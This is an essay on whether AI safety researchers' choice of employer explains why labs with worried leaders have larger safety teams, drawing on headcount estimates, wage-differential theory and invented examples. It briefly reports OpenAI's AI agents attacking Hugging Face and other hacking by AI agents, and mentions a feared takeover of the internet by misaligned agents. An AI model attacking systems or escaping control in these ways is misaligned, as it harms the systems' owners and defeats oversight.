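# How AI safety researchers' choice of employer affects the link between lab leaders' risk beliefs and safety staffing

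## Two explanations for safety teams at labs with worried leaders

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, known as labs, differ widely in how many safety staff they employ, meaning people whose main work is making AI systems safe. Their leaders also differ in how much danger they say they see in the technology. Many observers think the two are connected because leaders who fear catastrophe hire more people to prevent it. But researchers who expect catastrophe may also choose employers whose leaders expect it. A lab with a worried leader could then have a larger safety team even if that leader spent no more on safety than other leaders. How much of the link comes from researchers' choices is a question for labor economics, but nobody appears to have published an answer for AI labs.

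### The labs, their safety staff and their leaders

Five labs matter most for the comparison. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, part of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok.

Safety staff at these labs do several kinds of work. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, joined Anthropic in May 2024. He said his new team's work would include scalable oversight (supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided), weak-to-strong generalization (using a weaker model to train a stronger one) and automating alignment research, according to Lazzaro (2024), *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*.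 Other safety staff build defenses against misuse. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team until he resigned in 2026, said his achievements included developing defenses against AI-assisted bioterrorism and putting them into production, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened*. In NDTV Profit's *Can AI Drive Humanity To Extinction?*, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, described a mix of advance research, policy writing and evaluations with outside partners. Those partners aren't on the lab's payroll, so a headcount can miss some of its safety work.

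Professed concern means what a lab's leaders say publicly about catastrophic risk from AI, which may differ from what they believe. In autumn 2026, these statements ranged from alarm to little concern.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went furthest. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

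On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. "AI systems vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," he wrote in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day, he and the company's president, Greg Brockman, also called it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

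Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, described recent hacking by AI agents as "early warning shots" on 14 October 2026. He said later incidents could be major if companies and governments did not do more to secure the systems, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026). Cybernews' *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin* described him as optimistic overall. Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu now oversees operations, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). Hassabis may therefore no longer approve safety posts, which complicates the question of whose concern to count at Google DeepMind.

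Musk's position is hard to classify. He replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's September essay, but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this doesn't commit him to any particular policy.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is at the other end of the range. He rejected a coordinated slowdown in a post, which Mathur (2026) reported on 16 September in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*. "Trust and alignment are quickly becoming the most important capabilities," he wrote, meaning the ones that will distinguish competing products. He does take safety seriously as a product matter, and said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security.

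### The case that leaders build the teams

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) describes a ranking that people in AI safety generally accept. Anthropic devotes the most resources to making AI go well, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tie for second, and Meta and xAI come last. Apart from Musk, ranking the labs by how worried their leaders sound gives roughly the same order, so the leaders' statements may appear to be the cause.

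Leaders set the budgets that fund safety posts. The safety posts that exist because leaders chose to fund and fill them are the leader's hiring effect. Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports Brockman's statement that OpenAI had paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved engineers onto securing its systems after its AI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's leaders were able to increase the labor going into security without researchers changing employer.

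That episode is weaker evidence about beliefs than it looks, because a security failure prompted the shift and a leader with no fear of catastrophe might have ordered the same thing. Zuckerberg gives reasons that don't depend on such fear, namely that users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and that companies are liable for harm. So a lab will employ some safety staff even under a leader who never mentions catastrophe, and only the positions beyond that number can be due to a leader's concern.

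xAI also fits awkwardly in the ranking. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, made a rough estimate of safety staffing in March 2026. Her figures, as given in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, range from two or three people at xAI to about 200 at OpenAI. Musk's agreement with Amodei came six months later, so it cannot have affected that count. Still, a lab can have few safety staff even when its leader voices concern about risk.

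### The case that researchers choose the leaders

Leike's move is the standard example of the rival explanation. He left OpenAI saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products," and within weeks he had nearly the same job at Anthropic. He took his existing work to an employer he trusted more, rather than starting a new kind of work. Lazzaro suggested at the time that a lab's demonstrated commitment to safety could become a factor in hiring, alongside pay and access to computing chips.

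Amodei (2026) makes a broader claim from the employer's side in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. This is direct testimony for a recruitment effect, in which a lab gains safety staff because its leaders' professed concern attracts applicants. However, Amodei's strategy depends on the claim being true. He also doesn't say how many joined for this reason, his claim covers practices as well as words, and the thousands include recruits of every kind.

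Anthropic was attracting people in general, not only safety researchers. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) described a one-sided contest for engineers. Some of them may have come for the company's safety reputation, while others may have come because they thought it was winning. Safety researchers could have joined for that second reason too.

A worried leader also doesn't always keep a worried researcher. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the dangers of AI, despite Amodei's professed concern and two months before any of his equity would have vested. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and according to PBS, he complained that both companies cared more about beating competitors than about safety. Some researchers' alternative to working at one lab may be to leave AI labs altogether.

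The two explanations also overlap. Lazzaro notes that OpenAI never gave the superalignment team the resources it had promised, and both of the team's leaders resigned. In that case, the lab's decision about resources came first, and the researchers' decision to leave followed.

The recruitment explanation depends on the concern a leader expresses, since outsiders can respond only to what they see and hear, but the budget explanation depends on what the leader actually wants. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions a reading of Amodei's September essay as marketing ahead of a share offering, though he takes the essay at face value. A leader who feigned concern could attract applicants without funding any more safety posts, at least until employees compared the leader's words with the budget.

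### Two imaginary labs

In an invented example, two labs called Alder and Birch are the same size and pay the same salaries. Alder's leader says she fears catastrophe from AI, while Birch's leader says he does not. Alder has 80 safety staff and Birch has 20.

In the *budget story*, researchers do not care what lab leaders think about AI risk. About 300 people are qualified for safety work and would accept a job at either lab. Alder's leader funds 80 posts because she is worried about that risk. Birch's leader funds 20 because customers and lawyers want them. Both labs fill every post, and the other 200 people work elsewhere.

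In the *choice story*, each leader funds 80 posts, but only 100 people are qualified. Of these, 80 fear catastrophe and prefer Alder at the same salary, and the other 20 have no preference. The 80 fill Alder's posts and the 20 go to Birch, so the staffing figures are again 80 and 20, and 60 of Birch's posts stay empty.

Economists would describe the difference in terms of demand and supply. Demand for labor is the number of workers an employer wants at a given salary. Supply is the number of qualified people who would take the job at that salary. With salaries fixed, a lab ends up with whichever is smaller:

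safety staff = min(posts the lab funds, qualified people willing to fill them)

Birch has 20 safety staff in the budget story because demand stops at 20, and 20 in the choice story because supply does. (Birch could offer higher pay to fill its empty posts. The example rules that out to keep the arithmetic short.)

The choice story also involves selection, which means that two groups differ because of how their members came to be in them. Everyone on Alder's safety team fears catastrophe, and nobody on Birch's does, before either employer has influenced them. This kind of selection is called sorting, because workers end up at different employers according to their preferences. The budget story involves no sorting, and fearful researchers are about equally common at both labs.

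In both stories, the lab with the worried leader has more safety staff, and the correlation between concern and staffing is identical. But the effects of that concern differ. Each effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if Alder's leader had never felt or voiced any concern, with everything else unchanged.

### Effects on the lab, the gap and the total

The "effect" of a leader's concern can mean its effect on safety staff at that leader's own lab (the *lab question*), on the difference in safety staff between labs (the *gap question*), or on the total number of safety staff across all labs (the *total question*).

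In the budget story, the answer to all three questions is 60. If Alder's leader were not afraid, she would fund 20 posts, as Birch's leader does. Alder would have 60 fewer safety staff, the gap of 60 between the labs would disappear, and the total would fall from 100 to 40.

In the choice story, the fear felt by Alder's leader has different effects on Alder's safety staff, the gap between the two labs, and the total across both. Without her fear, she would still fund 80 posts, but the fearful researchers would have no reason to prefer her lab. Suppose they took lab jobs anyway and all 100 researchers split evenly between Alder and Birch. Alder would then have 50 instead of 80, so her fear adds 30 people to its staff. It adds 60 to the gap, because each person who picks Alder over Birch adds one to Alder's staff and takes one from Birch's. It adds nobody to the total, because the same 100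 people do safety work either way.

Two variations change the answers again. In the first, some fearful researchers refuse to work at any lab without a worried leader, as Coxon's exit suggests they might. If 40 of the 80 would otherwise leave for universities, Alder's leader is keeping 40 people in lab safety work. In the second, which changes the budget story, Birch's leader responds to Alder's example by funding 20 extra posts. This variation draws on Amodei, who says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic, and that those companies then become "much more interested" in the practice in question. He doesn't name a rival or a practice, and a company can be interested in a practice without funding posts.

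| Invented case | Alder and Birch with a worried leader at Alder | Alder and Birch without one | Effect on Alder | Effect on the gap | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget story | 80 and 20 | 20 and 20 | +60 | +60 | +60 |
| Choice story | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 | +30 | +60 | 0 |
| Choice story, where 40 researchers would otherwise leave lab work | 80 and 20 | 30 and 30 | +50 | +60 | +40 |
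| Budget story, where Birch copies Alder | 80 and 40 | 20 and 20 | +60 | +40 | +80 |

An outsider who sees 80 and 20 cannot tell which of the top three rows is true. The effect on the total in those rows ranges from 0 to 60, so the gap of 60 can overstate it. With copying, the gap understates the effect, shrinking to 40 while the effect on the total grows to 80. Whether a worried leader adds to the world's safety work depends on the total, and the gap is a poor guide to that.

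Judging how much of the gap in safety staffing between labs comes from researchers' choices takes five steps. The first is to measure the link between leaders' beliefs and staffing, by counting safety staff under a stated definition and rating what leaders say about risk. The second is to model researchers' choice of employer, by asking how much pay they will give up to work for one whose purpose they value, and where that leads them to work. The third is to record safety researchers' moves between labs and the reasons they gave. The fourth is to calculate how much those moves widen the gap, which depends on whether the losing lab hires replacements and where it finds them. The fifth is to test the two explanations on facts that they predict differently, such as whether labs with unworried leaders have safety posts they cannot fill.

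## Counting safety staff and rating leaders' concern

The labs don't say how many safety staff they have, and nobody appears to have rated their leaders' statements in a way that can be compared with staffing. Rough numbers suggest that Anthropic, whose chief executive sounds the most worried, has a larger share of its staff working on safety than the other labs do, though it probably doesn't have the largest safety team.

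### Olson's count

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson published the main public count in March 2026, in a column that Mint reprinted as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* She put the number of people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy at 373 across OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The four labs had more than 11,000 employees in total, so safety staff made up at most about 3.4%. Her count left out Meta.

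The labs had declined to give her figures, so she asked Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety-related work, including aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure, and preventing them from sending users into psychosis. The firm used broad criteria, counting people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff," safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which pay people for reporting flaws.

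The count could be too high or too low. It includes bug bounty participants, many of whom are outsiders, which inflates the number of employees. But a web search misses people who post little about their work, and Olson accepts that the analysis probably missed some relevant staff. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told her that the estimates were too low but again declined to supply better ones, and xAI didn't reply.

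Anthropic is the only lab with its own figure in the column. Glass.ai found 119 safety staff there, which the company said "materially understates" the true number. Mentat gives figures of about 200 for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but these aren't in the column, and Mentat doesn't say who reported them. It also wrongly describes the counting method as undisclosed. The two figures are consistent with the column's total of 373, since subtracting 119, 200 and 3 leaves 51 for Google DeepMind. But many other pairs of numbers would also fit, so both figures remain unconfirmed.

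The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) and asked for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on each safety team. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+." OpenAI named the leaders of its safety systems and alignment work and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming and safeguards. Meta named two teams, and none of the three gave sizes. The published answers contain no team sizes for Google DeepMind, and xAI didn't return the survey.

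### Numbers and shares

A big lab will employ more safety staff than a small one because it employs more people overall, so comparing the labs' priorities requires dividing each lab's safety staff by its total staff. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous blog post from the same month as Olson's column, puts OpenAI at about 4,500 employees and Anthropic at about 1,500. Olson gives about 4,000 for Google DeepMind. The blog is a weak source, so the shares below are illustrative.

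| Lab | Safety staff | All staff | Safety share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 200 (unconfirmed) | about 4,500 | 4.4% |
| Anthropic | 119 | about 1,500 | 7.9% |
| Google DeepMind | about 51 (by subtraction) | about 4,000 | 1.3% |
| xAI | 2 or 3 (unconfirmed) | more than 1,000 (by subtraction) | 0.3% or less |

OpenAI ranks first by number of safety staff, but Anthropic ranks first by their share of employees. This difference doesn't depend much on Mentat's figures. Olson's total leaves 254 safety staff for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI combined. Even if all 254 worked at OpenAI, they would be 5.6% of its employees, and if they all worked at Google DeepMind, they would be 6.4%, both below Anthropic's 7.9%. Anthropic could have the largest team only if xAI had at least 16 safety staff. If xAI had 15 or fewer, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would share at least 239, so one of them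 would have at least 120.

This ranking depends on an uncertain figure for Anthropic's total number of employees. If the company already had more than about 2,100 employees in March 2026, its share could have been below OpenAI's, depending on how the 254 are divided. With Mentat's figure of 200 for OpenAI, Anthropic would have needed nearly 2,700 employees to no longer rank first.

The share of staff who work on safety can also mislead, even when the totals are right. Some safety work, such as testing a new model before release, may take about as many people at a small lab as at a large one. If every lab needed 50 people for it, those 50 would be 3.3% of Anthropic's staff and 1.1% of OpenAI's, even if everyone were equally worried. Growth outside research also lowers the share. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI planned to reach 8,000 employees by the end of 2026, with the new hires going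 mainly into product development, engineering, research and sales. It would then need about 356 safety staff to keep its share at 4.4%. Epoch AI, a research group, found that sales and related roles grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions in a year, though job postings only show whom a lab wants to hire. Dividing by research staff alone would avoid this problem, but those totals aren't public either.

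### Which jobs count as safety work

Even when safety staff are defined by their main work, some jobs are hard to classify. Alignment researchers clearly qualify, and red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses before others do, are usually included. Trust-and-safety staff deal with abusive users and harmful content, which has less to do with catastrophe. Policy staff are also hard to classify because they may write rules for releasing dangerous models or lobby against regulation.

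The table shows how much this matters for two invented labs, Cedar with 4,000 employees and Dogwood with 1,000. Each row adds one group to those above it.

| Roles included | Cedar | Dogwood | Cedar's share | Dogwood's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 50 | 1.0% | 5.0% |
| and red-teamers | 70 | 65 | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| and engineers who build defenses against misuse | 100 | 80 | 2.5% | 8.0% |
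| and trust-and-safety staff | 220 | 90 | 5.5% | 9.0% |
| and policy staff | 260 | 100 | 6.5% | 10.0% |

Dogwood has more alignment researchers, but Cedar has the larger safety team once the count includes red-teamers. In the last row, Cedar's team is more than twice as big. Most of that difference comes from trust-and-safety staff, whom Cedar might need simply because it has more customers. Dogwood has a higher share of its staff in safety in every row. In the third row, for example, Dogwood's 80 safety staff make up 8% of its employees, while Cedar's 100 make up 2.5%.

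The narrow count is better for studying whether researchers choose employers by their leaders' beliefs, because alignment researchers are the group most likely to care what a leader thinks about catastrophe, whereas content moderators are employed because the product has users. The broad count is more useful for measuring how much labor goes into safety of every kind. The Future of Life Institute's survey question is a good template for either count. It asks companies to count each technical employee once, by primary team, and to separate immediate product safety, such as preventing jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions), from longer-term research.

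Counting people by their main job misses safety work that a lab spreads across other teams. Suppose a lab moves its 60 safety researchers into a research division, bringing it to 300 people who each spend a fifth of their time on safety. The lab still does 60 people's worth of safety work, but the count drops from 60 to zero because safety is nobody's main job. Anthropic made a version of this objection when it told Olson that safety was "not siloed into one function." A count by team name can also fall when the work hasn't changed, as might have happened when OpenAI disbanded a seven-person team in February 2026 and reassigned its members.

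Adding up the fraction of time each person spends on safety would solve the problem if those fractions were known. In a discussion of *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the analyst who made the estimates said he had guessed what fraction of staff at each non-technical organization focused on AI safety, and might have guessed too high. A commenter objected that his figures included Google DeepMind but left out other labs with safety or governance teams. Outsiders would find it even harder to estimate the fractions inside a lab that won't disclose its headcounts.

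Software is also taking over some of the work. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that, according to Anthropic, about 30,000 AI agents are doing research and engineering inside the company at any given time, and safety monitoring uses 6% to 12% of its computing resources, depending on the task. A lab could increase that monitoring without hiring anyone. Headcounts still matter for studying where researchers choose to work, but they are becoming a poorer measure of how much safety work a lab does.

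### Safety's share of published research

Labs can also be compared by their published research, without asking them for staff numbers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025), and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The study used Google's Gemini model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. It rounded the safety probability to a yes or no, so a title rated 55% likely to be about safety counted the same as one rated 99%.

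The author ran a separate regression for each lab to estimate how the chance that a publication was about safety changed over time. Each regression fitted straight segments joined at set dates, so the trend could change slope without jumping. He concluded that OpenAI does much better than its reputation and is improving, that Google DeepMind is improving slightly, and that Anthropic's safety share is in "very robust" decline. He thought someone judging OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equal.

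If that is right, the ranking by publications differs from both rankings by staff. Anthropic and OpenAI would be roughly level, with Google DeepMind below them. But the study can't separate the labs with much confidence. The author reports confidence intervals "at level 0.1," which normally means that about one in ten such intervals would miss the true value. In a second posting of the study, he adds that the intervals overlap or nearly overlap. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one would change a typical year's raw share by 17 percentage points.

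The intervals also don't account for errors in choosing what to count. A commenter pointed out that Anthropic puts many safety posts on a separate alignment blog, which the study seems to have missed. The author agreed that he would need a second version. The missing posts could explain some of Anthropic's low share, and some of the decline if more of its safety work moved to that blog over time. Another commenter noted that Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its Gemini models, which lowers its safety share. He also said that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. A lab that kept all of that research secret but published its safety work would look devoted to safety by this measure.

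The author had concerns about Google DeepMind, where safety researchers he knows report more difficulty getting resources or permission to publish. His results therefore partly measure what each lab allows its researchers to release. They are a reason to doubt OpenAI's poor reputation, but weak evidence of how many people do safety work there.

### Why safety grades can't measure leaders' beliefs

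The comparison also requires a number for each leader's concern, and the Future of Life Institute's grades look like a convenient one. On a scale where an A is 4.0, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and xAI 0.65. The four labs rank in the same order by their illustrative staff shares.

That match would prove very little, because the grades measure what companies do. Seven outside experts assessed nine companies on 37 indicators, including their tests for dangerous capabilities, their protections for whistleblowers and their published safety research. Safety staff produce much of this work, so a lab with more of them should get a better grade whatever its leader believes, and using the grades to explain staffing would be circular. The index criticizes xAI, for example, for having "no evidence of a meaningful safety team."

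Only one of the 37 indicators directly measures whether leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks and raise them with outside audiences. It is one of ten in the information-sharing category, and the overall grade is the average of six category grades. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, but if all ten counted equally, leaders' statements would make up about 1.7% of the overall grade. Because the weights varied and the institute publishes grades only for whole categories, outsiders can't work out a score for the statements.

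The index also found that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation, so conduct is a poor substitute for professed concern at those labs. The panel might also give companies some credit for sounding worried. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several panel members share significant concerns about advanced AI. A researcher could still use the institute's grading sheets, which collect evidence on each company's leaders for that one indicator, as a starting list of statements to rate.

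### Rating what leaders say

A fair rating has to use statements made before the staffing it is meant to explain. Safety staff talk to their leaders, so a large safety team might make a leader more worried, and a leader might also start sounding worried in order to recruit. Hiring also takes time, so the statements should come from months before the count. For Olson's count of March 2026, a reasonable window might run from the start of 2023 to September 2025.

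This rules out most of the statements that now make it easy to rank the leaders. Amodei's call to slow down, Zuckerberg's rejection of a slowdown and Altman's warning about systems beyond human control all date from autumn 2026. The choice of date can also change the ranking. Scripps News reported that by September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk had all recently voiced support for slowing development of the most advanced AI. A rating based on that month could put the three men close together, even though their labs probably had very different shares of staff working on safety.

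The natural choice is to use statements from whoever controlled the safety budget during the window. At Google DeepMind, that means Hassabis for the March 2026 count, since he didn't give up day-to-day control until August. The researcher should collect the same kinds of material for every leader, such as one long interview and one piece of public testimony a year. Otherwise a leader who writes long essays will supply a larger number of alarming sentences than one who rarely writes.

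Raters also need a scale with written rules. One possible version is:

- 0: the leader dismisses catastrophic risk or doesn't mention it.
- 1: the leader accepts that the risk is real when someone asks.
- 2: the leader raises it without prompting, as a serious possibility.
- 3: the leader says it justifies giving up something the lab wants, such as speed or revenue.

The autumn 2026 statements came too late to explain Olson's count, but they can help test the scale. Zuckerberg's remark about trust and alignment scores 0, because it concerns competing products. Hassabis's "early warning shots" probably scores 2. Amodei's call for a slowdown looks like a 3, but the conditions attached make it harder to score. The Future of Life Institute notes that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive had all expressed support for the option of a slowdown or pause, and that every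 such call depended on competitors in several countries stopping too. A leader who would stop only if everyone else did offers to give up much less than one who would stop alone, so raters should record the conditions separately.

The rating rules also have to say which dangers count. Olson writes that Musk and Altman founded OpenAI partly because they saw Google's purchase of DeepMind as dangerous corporate control of AI. This worry is about who owns the technology, and a lab could respond to it by building AI faster. Counting it as concern about catastrophe would raise both men's scores for a reason that has little to do with hiring alignment researchers.

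Raters shouldn't know the staffing figures. Someone who has read that xAI has two or three safety staff may treat an ambiguous remark by Musk as a joke and a similar remark by Amodei as sincere. Removing names helps, but anyone who follows AI will recognize some of the statements, so raters from outside the field are better. A language model would be a poor choice because its training data probably includes articles about the labs' reputations.

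Two raters should score every statement separately, and the researcher should report how often they agree. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure of agreement that corrects for chance. If the raters agree on 80% of statements and guessing would produce 40% agreement, kappa is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or about 0.67. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than guessing. A low value would suggest that the scale's rules or the leaders' statements are unclear.

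### How strong the link looks

Without such a rating, the case for a link rests mostly on Anthropic. According to Olson, Amodei co-founded it in 2021 as a more "safety-focused" lab, so he professed concern about five years before her count. At the time of the count, Anthropic had the highest share of safety staff among the three large labs, if the staff totals are about right. This fits the claim that worried leaders have more safety staff, but Anthropic is only one lab. If concern and staffing were unrelated, the lab with the most worried leader would still rank first out of four a quarter of the time.

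Even a perfect match between the rankings by concern and by safety share would be limited evidence. Four labs can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two rankings would match by chance about 4% of the time. The case is weaker if labs are ranked by number of safety staff instead of share, because Anthropic probably isn't first on that measure. Repeating the count every year with the same method would help more than refining a single count, since a researcher could then check whether a lab's safety share rises after its leader starts to sound more worried.

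## How much pay researchers give up for a mission

Some workers value an employer's mission apart from their pay. If safety researchers value working for leaders who fear catastrophe, a lab with such a leader should be able to hire the same people for less money than its rivals. The pay difference would then help measure how strongly researchers prefer worried leaders. The most detailed study from outside AI finds that workers at greener employers earn roughly 5% to 10% less. Public figures on lab pay don't allow a similar estimate for safety researchers.

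### Rosen's theory of pay and working conditions

The standard account is economist Sherwin Rosen's *The theory of equalizing differences* (1987), which treats a job as two transactions at once, in which the worker sells labor and buys the features of the job. *Equalizing wage differentials*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Williams (2015), works through Rosen's simplest case, where some jobs are clean, others are dirty, and equally productive workers differ only in how much they mind the dirt. Each worker takes a dirty job if it pays enough extra to make up for that dislike.

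The same reasoning applies to a lab whose mission some researchers like. Let *v* be the value in dollars a year that a researcher puts on working for that lab's mission. Let *d* be the amount by which a rival's pay exceeds the lab's. The researcher's choice is then:

join the lab with the preferred mission if *v* > *d*

A researcher for whom *v* equals *d* is indifferent between the two labs. The compensating wage differential is the pay difference that makes the marginal worker, the last one an employer needs to attract, indifferent.

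Rosen assumed that workers know what each job is like before they take it. That is a strong assumption for safety researchers, who can hear what a leader says but may not learn how much computing power their team will get until they have joined.

In this theory, cleaning up a workplace reduces output, so a firm does it only if the output lost per worker is worth less than the pay it saves. Suppose that cautious practices cost a lab $60,000 per researcher in lost revenue but let it pay each researcher $100,000 less. The lab gains $40,000 per researcher by being cautious, even if its leader has no fear of catastrophe. Low pay at a safety-minded lab would therefore be evidence of its researchers' preferences but not its leader's beliefs.

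### What the pay gap measures

Suppose five equally skilled researchers value a lab's mission at $0, $50,000, $100,000, $200,000 and $400,000 a year. The lab has to pay everyone the same salary, and a researcher who is indifferent between the lab and its rival joins the lab. If the lab needs three people, it can pay up to $100,000 less than its rival, since a larger gap would lose the researcher who values the mission at $100,000. If it needs four, it must also attract the researcher who values the mission at $50,000, so it can pay only $50,000 less.

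| Researchers the lab needs | Largest discount it can impose ($ thousand) | Average value its recruits put on the mission ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 |
| 3 | 100 | 233 |
| 4 | 50 | 188 |
| 5 | 0 | 150 |

The pay gap equals the value the marginal worker puts on the mission, and the average recruit may value it far more. With three recruits, the gap is 100 thousand, but they value the mission at 233 thousand on average. Economists call the 133 thousand difference a rent, a gain beyond what was needed to get someone to take the job.

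When the lab needs all five researchers, the pay gap is zero, even though four of them care about the mission. So equal pay at two labs doesn't prove that researchers don't care what leaders think. The gap shrinks as the lab grows, because the lab has to recruit beyond its keenest supporters. It would have to match its rival's pay even if nobody's convictions had weakened.

A researcher's rent is the most pay they would give up for the mission minus the pay they do give up, and it determines whether they stay when a rival raises its pay. Suppose the lab pays 100 thousand less than its rival, and its three researchers would give up at most 100, 200 and 400 thousand to work there. If the rival adds 150 thousand to its offers, the gap grows to 250 thousand. The first two researchers leave, and the third stays.

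How many people leave depends on how widely their preferences vary. Williams covers the case in which workers' values follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Applied to the two labs, with an average value of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, the formula becomes:

share choosing the lab with the mission = 1 − Φ((*d* − *m*) / *s*)

Here Φ is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below a given number. If researchers value the mission at 100 thousand on average and the pay gap is also 100 thousand, half of them choose the lab, however large *s* is. If the rival then adds another 50 thousand, 31% of researchers still choose the lab when *s* is 100 thousand, but fewer than 1% do when *s* is 20 thousand. The original pay gap and split between labs were the same in both cases, so an outsider can't work out from those alone how firmly researchers prefer the mission.

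### How ability hides the discount

Differences in skill between researchers can hide the discount in pay data. Suppose a lab's researchers are more skilled than a rival's, so the rival would pay them 150 thousand more than it pays its own staff. The lab pays them 100 thousand less than the rival would. Average pay at the lab is then 50 thousand higher than at the rival. Anyone comparing the averages would conclude that the lab's researchers give up nothing for the mission, when each of them gives up 100 thousand.

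Rosen expected this problem. In a passage quoted by Healthcare Economist (2012), he argued that workers who can earn more "spend" some of that advantage on better working conditions. Good conditions and high pay therefore tend to go together, which biases simple comparisons against finding a pay discount. The bias would run the other way if a mission attracted less able people, because their low pay would look like a sacrifice.

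In *Equalizing Differences in the Labor Market* (1980), Brown tried to solve this problem by following young men in the United States as they changed jobs. Comparing each man's pay across his own jobs removes the effect of any differences in ability that stay constant over time. But as Williams recounts, many of the estimates still had the wrong sign, with worse jobs appearing to pay less. One possible reason is that people often change jobs because their abilities, or employers' opinions of them, have changed. For example, an AI researcher who joins a mission-driven lab just after making a breakthrough might get a raise but still give up a larger one elsewhere.

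A better method is to compare several job offers that one person receives at the same time. Williams credits it to the economist Scott Stern, who used it in 2004. Stern collected offers to biologists finishing postdoctoral work and compared pay with how far each employer let its scientists take part in open science, for example by publishing their results. Among the offers each biologist received, those with more freedom to do science paid less. This result depended on comparing offers to the same person, so Stern's work is evidence both that scientists accept lower pay for something they value and that differences in ability can hide this.

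### Scientists who would give up publishing for free

Stern's results give an average price across offers, but sorting depends on how much individual researchers differ. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at firms with different publishing rules but otherwise similar jobs. This gave a required premium for each scientist, the extra pay that person would need to give up publishing. The premiums varied widely, and some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden. A firm could therefore keep its research secret without paying much extra if it hired people who didn't care about publishing.

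The same economists later surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates for *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014). Among those most likely to seek industrial research jobs, over a third would give up publishing for no extra pay. Others would hardly give it up at any salary. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, and those at leading institutions, demanded more pay to give up publishing, but they also cost more to hire when they could publish.

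If preferences about AI risk are similarly uneven, a lab with an unworried leader could fill a small safety team at ordinary salaries by hiring researchers who don't mind working for such a leader. It would have to pay a premium only after it ran out of them. A lab with a worried leader might attract the strongest researchers but still have to pay them well, because strong researchers have better offers elsewhere.

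Wanting to publish is only partly like wanting to prevent a catastrophe. Papers can advance a scientist's career, so a scientist may accept lower pay to publish in order to earn more later. Safety research can also build a reputation, so a researcher who takes a pay cut to join a lab that publishes its alignment work may be doing so partly for the career benefits. The PhD candidates were also answering a survey, and might have chosen differently if they had been offered real contracts.

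### The discount at greener employers

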